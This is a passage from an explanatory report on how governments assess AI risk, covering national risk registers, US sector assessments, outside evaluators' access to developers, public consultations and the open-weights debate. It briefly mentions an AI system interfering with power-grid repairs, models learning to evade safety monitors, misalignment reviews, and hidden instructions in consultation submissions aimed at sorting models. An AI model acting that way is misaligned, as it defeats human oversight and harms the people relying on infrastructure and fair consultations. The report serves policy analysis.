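Britain discovered the limit of that argument during the COVID-19 pandemic. Before 2023, the register's pandemic scenario was based on a disease like influenza, on the assumption that the plans would largely work for other respiratory diseases. After the pandemic, the government began using several varied scenarios to assess impacts. A plan for a power cut likewise assumes that engineers can restore the supply and that it will stay on. If an AI system were still active in the network and interfering with repairs, engineers would need a different plan.

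The government published the next edition on 14 July 2026 with seven new risks. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* lists cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems among them and links these to the rapid spread and growing sophistication of AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, some of the new scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties. In these scenarios, AI helps attackers, which makes it easier to score because officials already know how to assess an attack on a water company. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* lists the loss of drinking water, whatever its cause, among the most significant risks facing the country.

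The register came out four and a half months before the Zero Energy results. In December, Haigh advised organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. By that standard, the government's chronic risks analysis should also be reviewed, and a cyber score from July may already need review. Since 2025, officials have been able to update individual risks in the classified assessment whenever the evidence changes, but the public cannot see whether they have done so until the next edition is published.

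### Seventeen American assessments

The United States tried to assess AI's risks one industry at a time. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, such as energy, water and health care, to evaluate how using AI could expose each sector to failures and attacks. The agencies had 90 days to give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) their first assessments and had to repeat them every year.

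The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the first round in *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (December 2024). It reviewed 17 assessments, covering 16 sectors and one subsector, and checked whether each agency had done six things:

- documented its method
- identified how the sector uses or might use AI
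- identified the potential risks, including how likely they were
- evaluated the level of each risk, from its likelihood and the size of the harm
- identified ways to reduce the risks
- matched those measures to particular risks

None of the 17 assessments fully covered all six. Every agency had identified uses of AI, but most had not fully identified the risks and their likelihood. No agency had fully evaluated the level of risk, because none had measured both likelihood and harm, so none could fully match its countermeasures to the risks. The assessments showed where AI was in use and what worried the agencies, but not which problem to fix first.

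The agencies pointed out that they had been given very little time. GAO put much of the blame on DHS, whose initial guidance had not asked for everything on the list. An agency could also have come closer to meeting GAO's criteria by adding an unsupported likelihood score of "2 out of 5" to every risk, without learning any more about the danger. Stating a range and the reasons for it would have been more useful, as would saying that the likelihood was unknown and still ranking the risks by their possible harm.

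DHS issued a better template in August 2024, but GAO found that it still did not fully cover how to identify risks and their likelihood. GAO recommended that DHS close the remaining gaps in time for the assessments due in January 2025, and the department agreed. On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order, which ended the annual requirement. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instead proposed a centre where infrastructure companies and the government could share information about threats to and from AI. Such a centre can warn a water company about a new kind of attack, but it doesn't give the government a comparison of risks across sectors, which was the purpose of the assessments.

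### What developers let outsiders see

Only the developer of a closed model can provide a version with the safeguards switched off, so AISI could not have run Zero Energy as it did without OpenAI's cooperation. AISI has described its security work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary. It could get the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without their developers' help and compare them with closed models. By early December, AISI had published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI models. It expected to test other companies' models later, and their absence from the results so far is not evidence that they are safer.

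Companies have started giving some outside evaluators much deeper access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, the independent evaluation group, would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced arrangements with four organisations, including METR. These organisations may publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

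This is a clear improvement on the early audits, in which a developer could block bad results, but the comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement look better than it is. Unlike a bank, a developer can choose its evaluator, negotiate what the evaluator may look at, and end the evaluation when the contract runs out. Governments that use these evaluators' findings, as the UN panel did with METR's investigation of the OpenAI incident, therefore depend on terms that the companies have agreed to.

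METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, shows why access matters. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing unintended goals was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

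A risk assessment that records only the word "low" leaves out the most important information, the reason the risk is low. If safeguards are keeping the risk low, it may stay low as models improve, but if the models are just not capable enough yet, the rating has to be reviewed with every more capable model. The Zero Energy results show how much can change in eight months.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Such omissions can have a large effect. Suppose a company has recorded 20 cases of a model misbehaving, 12 of which its monitors caught. If it publishes ten cases, including nine that the monitors caught, readers will estimate that the monitors catch 90% of misbehaviour, rather than the 60% they would estimate from all 20 cases.

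The company in this example may have honest reasons for publishing only some cases. An attacker or a future model could learn to evade the monitors from a detailed account of a case they missed, so a careful security officer would remove the failures first. Even justified secrecy can therefore make the public evidence look more reassuring than the full record. An evaluator who has seen that record can correct for this without revealing the details, by publishing how many cases the company withheld and whether they made the evaluator more or less worried.

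## Who is heard in open consultations, and does it change the result?

In an open consultation, a ministry publishes a set of questions and anyone may reply before the deadline. Respondents therefore select themselves, whereas officials choose who sits on a panel and which contractor writes a study.

The questions strongly shape the answers. One question in Canada's 2025 consultation was how the country could get "more and stronger AI industrial champions" (reprinted in *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy*, 2026, from ISED, the Canadian innovation ministry). Somebody who doubts that Canada needs such champions can skip the question or use the space to object to it. The deadline also affects who is heard, because a company with policy staff can write a good submission in a month, but a charity run by volunteers may not manage it.

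After the deadline, officials sort the replies by theme and usually publish a summary or a response. Whether they must answer the comments depends on the country and the type of document. When a US agency makes a binding regulation, it must respond to significant comments, and a court can strike the rule down if it doesn't. The US and Canadian consultations described below informed strategies that were not legally binding, so officials did not have to respond.

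### Why the number of replies means little

Governments consult the public to gather facts, learn what people want, and build legitimacy, meaning people's willingness to accept a decision even if they dislike it. For each purpose, officials may be tempted to count the replies as if they had run a poll.

One submission is enough to bring a fact to officials' attention. If a hospital writes that a diagnostic AI tool fails on images from older scanners, officials should check the claim, and 500 more letters about the same scanners would add little.

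Preferences can be counted, but the people who reply to a consultation are not a representative sample of the public. Suppose 10% of a million people strongly oppose a policy and the other 90% mildly favour it. If 1% of opponents and 0.05% of supporters write in, the ministry receives 1,000 replies against the policy and 450 for it, so 69% of replies oppose a policy that 90% of people favour. A larger response doesn't help, because the figure would still be 69% if everyone were ten times as likely to reply.

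A consultation's legitimacy depends mostly on what officials do with the replies. A record number of replies shows only that many people wanted a say. People find it easier to accept a decision if they can see that officials understood their argument and had a reason to reject it.

### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models but describes many of these duties in broad terms. A code of practice fills in the details, including how developers of the most powerful models should assess and reduce serious risks. Signing is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs can show it complies with the Act by following the code.

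The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair the drafting, and they divided the subject among four working groups, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The groups covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical ways to reduce risks, and governance inside companies. About 1,000 stakeholders took part at first. That number grew to more than 1,400 by the end, and together they attended 18 meetings and sent over 1,600 responses to three drafts, according to closing figures republished by CEPIC, a trade body for picture agencies.

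This was more demanding than an ordinary call for comment, because participants could see how the text changed and object again. It was also fast. The chairs published the first draft on 14 November 2024, and comments closed two weeks later. According to the European Commission, participants could comment during a meeting or in writing, and the chairs received 354 written submissions. If each participant sent at most one, about two-thirds sent none. When the second draft came out in December, the chairs acknowledged in their European Commission statement that they had had little time since receiving the comments, and had concentrated on clarifying the text, adding essential details and keeping the duties proportionate.

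Unlike most participants, model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, who shared the minutes with everyone else. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that this was privileged access, while others were mostly limited to large online meetings. A good argument for separate workshops is that developers know better than anyone whether a proposed test is practical. But the same argument applies to other people with specialised knowledge. According to the European Commission, by the third draft the chairs were also planning to invite civil society organisations to further discussions.

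The developers could also refuse to sign. A voluntary code that no large company signs is of little use to the Commission, so the chairs had to care more about the developers' objections than about a charity's. Meta did refuse, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The developers' power was limited because the Act's duties also apply to companies that don't sign.

No published study seems to have traced the 1,600 responses through to the final code of July 2025, but the drafts contain some evidence. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that developers of the most powerful models had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of additional risks for them to consider. The final code names four risks that these developers must always assess: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and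 nuclear weapons. Pressure from companies that wanted fewer duties could explain the change, as could the chairs' view of which risks belong in a code for the most powerful models.

### Ten thousand comments for the White House

On 6 February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for comments by 15 March on a planned AI Action Plan. President Trump had already decided the general direction in an executive order on 23 January. NITRD, the federal office that handled the request, summarised it as being about how to sustain American dominance in AI and keep unnecessarily burdensome requirements off private companies.

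The office received 10,068 submissions and published them in April. The White House took the volume as a sign of Americans' deep interest in AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, used AI to sort the submissions for *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). Individuals sent 9,313 of them, and about 95% of those related to copyright, with many about the effect on artists. Over 90% of individuals' submissions were very short, negative in tone and, in IFP's judgement, without substance.

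Copyright probably dominates these comments because artists and writers told one another about the consultation, not because it is almost the only thing Americans worry about in AI. The comments are good evidence that many people in creative work feel wronged, but an official who wanted to know how many would need a proper survey.

Other consultations have drawn different respondents. A 2024 US consultation on whether developers should release their models' weights had more technical questions and drew only about 330 comments. In Australia, 36% of respondents to a call for comment on AI were individuals, 24% were firms and 14% were non-profits, according to *Lost in Translation* (2025). That study compared three countries and attributed the differences partly to how each government publicised and designed its call.

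IFP found 721 American submissions from organisations and extracted 4,784 recommendations from them. Of these, 1,129 were about infrastructure, 721 about security and 605 about evidence of AI's risks. The leading AI developers tended to write about infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. This is awkward for a government that wants to assess the risks, because these companies have the most evidence about them. But *The People Have Spoken*, by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, compared the positions of industry and civil society and found that companies didn't all want the same thing.

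The White House released its 28-page plan on 23 July. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared it with 755 comments from organisations and academics.

| Relation to the organisations' comments | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Common in the comments and taken up in the plan | AI education and retraining; data centres and energy; cooperation between government and companies |
| More prominent in the plan than in the comments | Opposition to "woke AI"; chip manufacturing and export controls; discouraging states from regulating AI |
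| Common in the comments but missing from the plan | Copyright; a national privacy law; guardrails for high-risk uses |

Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, reached a similar result with topic modelling, a statistical method for finding groups of words that tend to occur together. They compared the subjects that individuals, academics and companies wrote about with those in the plan. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns, such as security and development, and gave less space to individuals' concerns about AI's effect on their lives.

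Neither comparison shows that companies changed the plan. Topic modelling detects shared subjects, not agreement, so a chapter rejecting every complaint from artists would have made the plan look closer to the artists' comments. The administration and many companies also wanted some of the same things before the consultation opened, so a researcher measuring influence needs to know what officials intended beforehand. California's working group made this partly possible by publishing a draft and a list of changes, but the White House published only its finished plan.

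The consultation did little to give the plan legitimacy on copyright. Nearly all of the individual respondents had raised the subject, but the plan doesn't mention it, so they received no concession and no written reason. Trump had evidently heard their complaint, since he argued in his speech on the plan that copyright enforcement should not go so far as to hold back innovation.

### Canada's thirty days

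Canada consulted the public from 1 to 31 October 2025. More than 11,300 respondents gave over 64,600 answers to 26 questions. ISED called it the largest public consultation in its history. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, also appointed a task force of 28 people, who wrote 32 reports.

Critics objected to the process almost immediately. More than 160 organisations and experts signed an open letter against it, and the CCLA, a civil liberties association, complained that the questions focused more on AI's economic benefits than on its harms. The list of questions supports this complaint, with seven of the 26 about commercialising AI, scaling up companies and attracting investment, and three about safety and public trust. Some of the critics set up their own People's Consultation on AI.

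The law professor Teresa Scassa notes in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the government had originally expected the task force to report within a month as well. The task force's reports did not come out until early February 2026, but the public, who had the least support, got no extension. Short deadlines favour people who can set other work aside.

ISED's summary gives slightly more space to the 28 task force members than to the 11,300 members of the public. Its web page, *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, lists 35% of participants as working in information technology, but that percentage covers only the 1,860 respondents who named a sector. Those 645 people are less than 6% of all participants.

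The summary often uses phrases such as "respondents strongly emphasized". BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* observed that it isn't clear who held these views, or how many people did. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, criticised the impression of agreement that such language creates. The summary acknowledges that respondents were divided between optimism and scepticism, but it doesn't show where the division lay. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* searched the replies for keywords and found that ethical harms were about as prominent as economic growth. Keyword searches are a rough measure, partly because people answering a question about growth will use the word whatever they think of it.

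Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the finished strategy on 4 June 2026. No systematic comparison of the strategy with the replies seems to exist, but the table compares the requests in ISED's summary with the strategy's contents. The right-hand column draws on *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (BetaKit, 2026) and the legal analysis *Canada’s ‘AI for All’ strategy chooses flexibility over rules* (Durell, Emery and colleagues, 2026).

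| What the public asked for, according to ISED | What the strategy contains |
|---|---|
| A national AI literacy strategy | A National AI Literacy Initiative, with entry-level training for all Canadians |
| Certification standards based on risk | A certification programme for trustworthy AI products, with no details at launch |
| Computing facilities under Canadian control | An extra $700 million for an existing fund that pays for access to computing |
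| Cautious adoption of AI, based on evidence | A target of raising business adoption from 12% to 60% by 2034 |
| Strict regulation, with penalties and liability | Promised laws on privacy and online safety, but no comprehensive AI law |

The public's apparent successes in the first three rows do not show that its replies made any difference, because the task force had made similar requests. The two groups differed more on how fast to adopt AI, and there the strategy is closer to the task force's position. That doesn't prove that the task force was responsible, because the government had announced at the start of the consultation that it wanted to accelerate adoption.

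The strategy also gives $50 million to the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which evaluates AI models. A respondent worried about risk could fairly call this a partial success.

### Meetings, money and careers

A public process can be captured without bribery or lying if officials hear one kind of argument far more often than another. In 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, senior Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI, according to a count by Corporate Europe Observatory. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. The count doesn't show how the meetings affected decisions, and companies affected by a law have good reason to ask for meetings. But an official whose meetings followed this pattern would know the companies' objections much better than anyone else's.

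Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in 2024 about how the industry influences regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned academic capture, for example through research funding. These opinions from a small group identify possible routes of influence but don't show how strong each one is. They do suggest that counting lobbyists' meetings misses much of the industry's influence.

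Appointments can narrow the range of advice a government receives. Canada's task force had three advisers on commercialising AI, all of them executives of technology companies. Its four advisers on scaling up companies and attracting investment were a partner in a venture capital firm, the head of an association of technology companies, and both the founder and the chief executive of a start-up programme, Creative Destruction Lab. These advisers know a great deal about how companies grow, but they were unlikely to recommend that Canada have fewer AI companies.

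A different complaint is that one school of AI safety, which concentrates on catastrophic risks such as loss of control, has too much influence. A few philanthropic funders pay for much of its work. In October 2023, Politico reported that one of the major funders, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was financing fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. A separate organisation, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, placed the fellows. Critics feared that they would draw attention away from present harms such as discrimination and towards rules that would entrench the leading companies.

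The people who lead AI assessments are also a fairly small group. Besides his roles on the two international panels, Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the EU code's working groups. The vice-chairs included Rishi Bommasani, first-named author of the California report; Marta Ziosi, first-named author of the survey of open problems in AI risk management; and Daniel Privitera, lead writer of the first International AI Safety Report. This overlap does not imply anything improper, and the four do not all hold the same views.

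The two complaints overlap because safety organisations and AI companies have financial ties and people move between them. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Yet the organisations and the companies often want different things. When California debated SB 1047, prominent AI safety groups supported the bill while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. An official who treats them as a single lobby will misread such disputes.

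The same evidence can support both complaints. For example, the third draft of the EU code made the assessment of discrimination optional. A critic of industry could see this as companies escaping a duty, while a critic of the safety school could see it as that school's priorities displacing those of civil rights groups. An investigator would need the workshop minutes, the written comments and the chairs' reasons to settle the matter.

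The usual defence for consulting the same people repeatedly is that few people understand these systems. If the pool of experts is small enough, chance alone would usually produce some overlap. Suppose 50 people in the world are qualified to judge a technical question, and two governments each pick ten of them at random. The two groups will have two members in common on average, and the chance that they have none is about 8%. If 500 people were qualified, the average overlap would be 0.2 members.

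Overlap is therefore weak evidence of favouritism in a field as small as the study of loss of control. But thousands of people know how hospitals buy software, how employers use hiring tools or what copyright law allows. If a government's advisers on those subjects also come from the same few organisations, the overlap must have a cause other than a shortage of experts. Even in a small field, that shortage is no excuse for officials' failure to publish the advisers' interests, as the dispute over the UN panel's members showed.

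### Machines that sort the replies

British officials run about 500 public consultations a year, and processing the responses costs an estimated £20 million, according to the government's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. That is an average of £40,000 per consultation. To reduce the cost, the government's Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult. For each question, it uses a language model to list the themes in the replies, then matches every reply to the themes that fit. DSIT's *Consult* gives the hypothetical example of a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, where the themes could include freedom of choice and making healthy food cheaper.

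*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) tested the tool on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, which received about 2,000 responses. The evaluation compared the tool's choices with those of human reviewers and found that the tool was generally good at matching responses to themes. Its F1 score was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. F1 combines the share of the tool's labels that match the reviewers' labels with the share of the reviewers' labels that the tool finds. For example, if the reviewers attach 100 labels and the tool attaches 110, of which 80 match, the score is 2 × 80 / (100 + 110), or 0.76.

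The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that the tool scored 0.79 and 0.82 on a later call for views by the Independent Water Commission. Human reviewers scored 0.74 when compared with one another. By this measure, the tool is about as reliable as a civil servant, because people also disagree about what a reply means.

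The Scottish reviewers left the tool's themes unchanged for 60% of responses, and their corrections had a negligible effect on which themes were the most common. The 60% may overstate the tool's accuracy, because the easiest choice for a reviewer who starts from its answer is to leave it unchanged. The stable ranking is reassuring if officials want to know the most common themes, but less so if they are looking for facts that only a few people reported. Suppose 40 of 2,000 respondents make an unusual point and the tool files 30 of them under another theme. That is only 1.5% of all responses and would barely change an F1 score for the whole consultation, but officials would miss three-quarters of the people who made the point.

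The government planned to use Consult on major consultations without officials reading every reply, according to a 2025 UK government press release. Officials would still check the themes and could search the replies through a dashboard. For a consultation with 100,000 replies, this is probably better than the realistic alternative of a tired team skimming them. But respondents who were promised a hearing might reasonably want to know that a person may never read their replies.

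In Canada, ISED used a commercial survey tool and four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to sort the answers into themes and help write the summary. Human reviewers checked the results at several stages, and parts of the report repeat or paraphrase the models' output. ISED reports that at least 90% of answers were sorted correctly, which means up to about 6,500 of the 64,600 could have been sorted wrongly. BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start* argued that the methodology would not fare well in scientific peer review.

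ISED also created a conflict of interest. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, sat on the task force, and ISED applied the same method to the task force's reports as to the public's answers, so her company's model helped summarise her own advice. There is no sign that this changed anything, and ISED disclosed both facts, but it could have left Cohere's model out when summarising the task force's reports.

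Because ISED published the raw answers, outsiders could check the summary. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, examined the replies on education and public trust. He converted each person's reply and each of the official summary's six sentences into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A reply's coverage score was its similarity to the closest summary sentence, and he counted people as excluded if their score was more than one standard deviation below the average.

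The first version of the study reported that the summaries excluded 16.9% of people on education and 15.3% on trust. These totals are not very informative, because the cutoff was one standard deviation below the average, and about 16% of values in any bell-shaped distribution fall below that point. The differences between groups are more informative. The summaries excluded 88% of the 193 people who distrusted technology companies and their oversight, 79% of the 173 critics of educational technology, and none of the 503 people who wrote about building public trust in AI.

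Mahajan's figures only partly support his conclusion that dissenters were left out. Fewer than 1% of the 304 people sceptical about AI in education fell below the line, while half of a group that wanted transparency and regulation did. The summary also mentions strong scepticism about generative AI, so some people may have scored low only because they worded their views differently from the summary. Very short replies also scored lower, which puts people who write little at a disadvantage whatever they believe.

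The first version also claimed that six replies chosen at random would have represented the public better than the official summary. That claim came from comparing whole replies with single sentences, and it did not hold in the revised version. The Living Library, an online digest, carries the new abstract under the same title. The official summaries had higher average coverage than random text of exactly the same length, though whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the model used to measure meaning. Low coverage was still concentrated among critics of educational technology and people who distrusted technology and its oversight. Passages selected from the replies covered more views in the same space, so ISED could have represented these groups better without a longer summary.

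### Letters that nobody wrote

Mass campaigns were a problem for consultations before language models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal its net neutrality rules. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies submitted millions in the names of real people without their consent, and one college student used software to submit 7.7 million under invented names.

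Many mass campaigns are easier to detect because they repeat the same sentences, but language models can word every comment differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments the government received. People who tried to tell them from genuine ones did no better than chance. Weiss then told the agency what he had done and asked it to withdraw them. Current models write far better than GPT-2, and can give each invented citizen a job, a home town and a complaint.

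If software then sorts the replies, AI may be both writing and sorting some of them. Consult's accuracy tests measure whether it interprets replies correctly, which doesn't protect against a well-written fake. A submission could also contain hidden instructions intended to influence the model that sorts it. Officials can't simply reject everything an AI helped to write, because someone who is dyslexic or writes in a second language may use a chatbot to express a genuine opinion.

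Checking identities would stop some of the abuse, but it would also discourage people with a good reason to stay anonymous, such as employees of AI companies. About 40% of the individuals who wrote to the White House were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym. Officials can protect themselves more easily by not treating the number of replies as evidence. Ten thousand generated letters repeating one argument would then count as one argument. But they can still make a useful reply hard to find, and officials will have to check whether a striking first-hand account of harm is true.

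## Why can similar evidence lead to opposite recommendations?

On 26 February 2024, Gladstone AI delivered its action plan to the US State Department. The same day, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked the public whether developers should be free to publish the weights of powerful AI models, a question the plan also covered. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. According to TIME, Gladstone wanted authorities to "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of such weights, possibly with jail terms for offenders. Five months later, NTIA advised the government to monitor the risks and leave publication legal for the time being.

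The two documents agree that users can cheaply remove the safeguards from a published model and that nobody can take published weights back. If such a model later turns out to be dangerous, Edouard Harris told TIME, "all you can do is just take the damage". NTIA wrote that a release "cannot feasibly be reversed". More research on either point would not have brought the two recommendations closer.

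### Nine questions and 332 comments

The consultation began with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required the Commerce Department to consult the public, confer with the State Department and report on both the benefits and the risks of "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts build biological weapons, or could easily be modified to do so. By contrast, Gladstone's client, a bureau that deals with weapons, had asked about risks.

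NTIA's request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (Federal Register, 2024), gave people 30 days to answer nine questions, most with several parts. NTIA asked what "open" should mean, how the risks of open models compare with those of closed ones, and what benefits open models have. It also asked how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, whether there is any way to regain control of published weights, and whether training compute would remain a useful threshold in the long term.

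NTIA received 332 comments and held two public events. Its 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, draws largely on this feedback and weighs three policies: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or actively promoting openness.

### The marginal-risk test

NTIA counted only the marginal risks and benefits of open weights, and it set three conditions:

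1. The risk is greater for models with open weights than for similar models with closed weights.
2. It is greater for these models than for smaller AI models and for other technology, such as search engines.
3. It comes from models that developers have yet to publish, over and above those already in circulation.

The third condition is there because a ban cannot recall weights that have already been published. Commenters generally agreed with the approach, though NTIA added that publishing an unsafe system is not wise just because another one already exists.

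In 2024, NTIA found that no model then available, open or closed, helped people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons more than information already on the internet did. It could not determine how much open models helped hackers, but it listed their benefits to competition, academic research, privacy and cyber defence. For example, a hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient data to the developer.

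NTIA concluded that the evidence justified neither restrictions now nor a promise never to impose them. The fact sheet issued with its report on 30 July limited the advice against restrictions to currently available systems (NTIA, 2024). NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act when the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits.

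An appendix illustrates how this could work for weapons. Officials would track the least qualified person who could make a particular weapon with a model's help, from someone with a specialised doctorate down to an average adult. They would also track how hard the materials are to buy. If someone with a master's degree could make the weapon using materials from a specialist supplier with no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If the supplier were heavily regulated, the government would do nothing until someone with only a bachelor's degree could make the weapon. Officials would not need to agree on the probability of an attack, because they can test whether a threshold has been crossed.

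### What became of the advice

This approach depends on monitoring, and NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that had commissioned the report. His AI Action Plan that July encouraged open models and kept NTIA's advice not to restrict weights, but it omitted the thresholds that were supposed to show when that advice no longer applied. The plan did retain some of the testing. According to the Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, was to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with developers.

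Meanwhile, the evidence changed. NTIA had proposed watching the best closed models for early warning of what open ones would soon be able to do. OpenAI's April 2025 warning about biological threats, which the California report cited, concerned closed models of this kind. NTIA had also asked officials to measure the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open one. Britain later estimated this at four to six months for hacking, about as long as the five months NTIA took to consult the public and publish its report.

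### Where the two reports part

| | Gladstone AI | NTIA |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Forecasts of what models would be able to do within a few years | Mostly evidence about models that already existed |
| Baseline | In effect, a world in which a few secured laboratories hold the most dangerous models | Closed models, other technology and weights already published |
| Burden of proof | Uncertainty is a reason for a wide margin of safety | Restrictions need significant evidence of risk |
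| Values | Preventing catastrophe comes first, at some cost to industry | Competition, research, privacy and fairness also count |

The disagreement in the first row is more about which facts are relevant than about the facts themselves. Gladstone's forecast that models would help design bioweapons within three years is compatible with NTIA's finding that they did not yet do so. But a ban can only stop the release of weights that nobody has published, so a government that waits for evidence from published models will always be too late to restrict the models that provide it. NTIA acknowledged that the evidence for a restriction might arrive only after the dangerous models were out.

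Assessors who agree on every number can also give opposite advice because they use different baselines. Suppose ten open models are released one after another, and each adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster. A regulator who compares each model only with those already in circulation will find it almost harmless and approve all ten. Together they add a full percentage point, so an assessor who measures from the start of the series may advise against approval.

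On the burden of proof, Harris and colleagues argue that the "severity, uncertainty, and irreversibility" of the risks call for a wide margin of safety. NTIA treated uncertainty about the risks as a reason to gather more evidence before imposing a restriction.

Harris and colleagues knew that a ban would have downsides. Edouard Harris called open source "overall massively positive for the world" and said the team had spent a lot of time looking for alternatives. But they made a value judgment to give more weight to the worst outcome.

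### The arithmetic of a restriction

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much each of these differences matters. Suppose publishing a model adds some chance of a $100 billion loss, and a restriction would halve that added chance but cost $300 million in lost research and business.

| Added chance of the loss | Expected loss if published | Saved by the restriction | Saving minus the $300 million cost |
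|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $100 million | $50 million | –$250 million |
| 0.6% | $600 million | $300 million | 0 |
| 2% | $2 billion | $1 billion | $700 million |

The restriction is worth its cost only if the added chance exceeds 0.6%. An official who accepts an estimate of 0.1% would therefore oppose it, while one who accepts 2% would support it. Both could cite respectable experts, because estimates in the expert surveys described earlier differed by even more.

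The break-even chance also depends on how much risk the restriction prevents and how the harm is weighed against the cost. Greg Allen, the think-tank critic of Gladstone's compute ceiling, asked TIME whether an American ban would just move the open-source community to Europe. If foreign developers published similar models and the restriction prevented only a tenth of the added risk, the break-even chance would rise to 3%, and the restriction would not be worth its cost even if the chance of disaster were 2%. If "substantially outweigh" means that the saving must be at least twice the cost, the original break-even chance rises to 1.2%. Someone who considers the disaster ten times as bad as its monetary cost, perhaps because many people would die, would lower it to 0.06%.

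An official who cannot tell whether 0.1% or 2% is right still has to choose. One rule is to weight the two figures by how credible they are, which favors restriction if there is more than about a 26% chance that the higher one is correct. Another rule is to prepare for the worst. If the higher figure is right, publication has an expected cost of $2 billion and restriction $1.3 billion (half the expected loss plus the $300 million), so a cautious official restricts regardless of how credible that figure is. The weakness of this rule is that anyone can win the argument by describing a sufficiently terrible possibility.

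### When waiting is worth paying for

The calculation so far treats the decision as final, but a government can often wait and learn more before deciding. Whether waiting helps depends on which choices the government can undo.

If there is a 20% chance that the higher figure is right and an 80% chance that the lower one is, publishing now has an expected cost of $480 million. A permanent restriction costs $540 million, including the remaining risk, so publication looks better. A third choice is for the developer to hold the weights back for a year, at a cost of $50 million, while testers find out which figure is right. The developer then publishes if it is the lower one and makes the restriction permanent if it is the higher one. The expected cost is $50 million for the delay, plus 80% of $100 million, plus 20% of $1.3 billion, or $390 million in total.

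Waiting is therefore $90 million better than publishing, even though a permanent ban is worse. Waiting is better because the developer cannot recall published weights. If it could, it could publish immediately, run the tests at the same time and withdraw the model if the results were bad.

The benefit disappears if nobody learns anything during the year, because the developer would then publish anyway, $50 million worse off. This is the best argument for NTIA's position that prohibiting publication would cut off the research that shows how dangerous open models are. But testers can also learn a lot from a model before its weights are public, and NTIA wanted the government to decide which models should be tested before release. On this point NTIA was closer to Gladstone than the headlines suggested. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a related compromise, in which developers release weights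 in tiers as they demonstrate that a model is safe enough for wider access.

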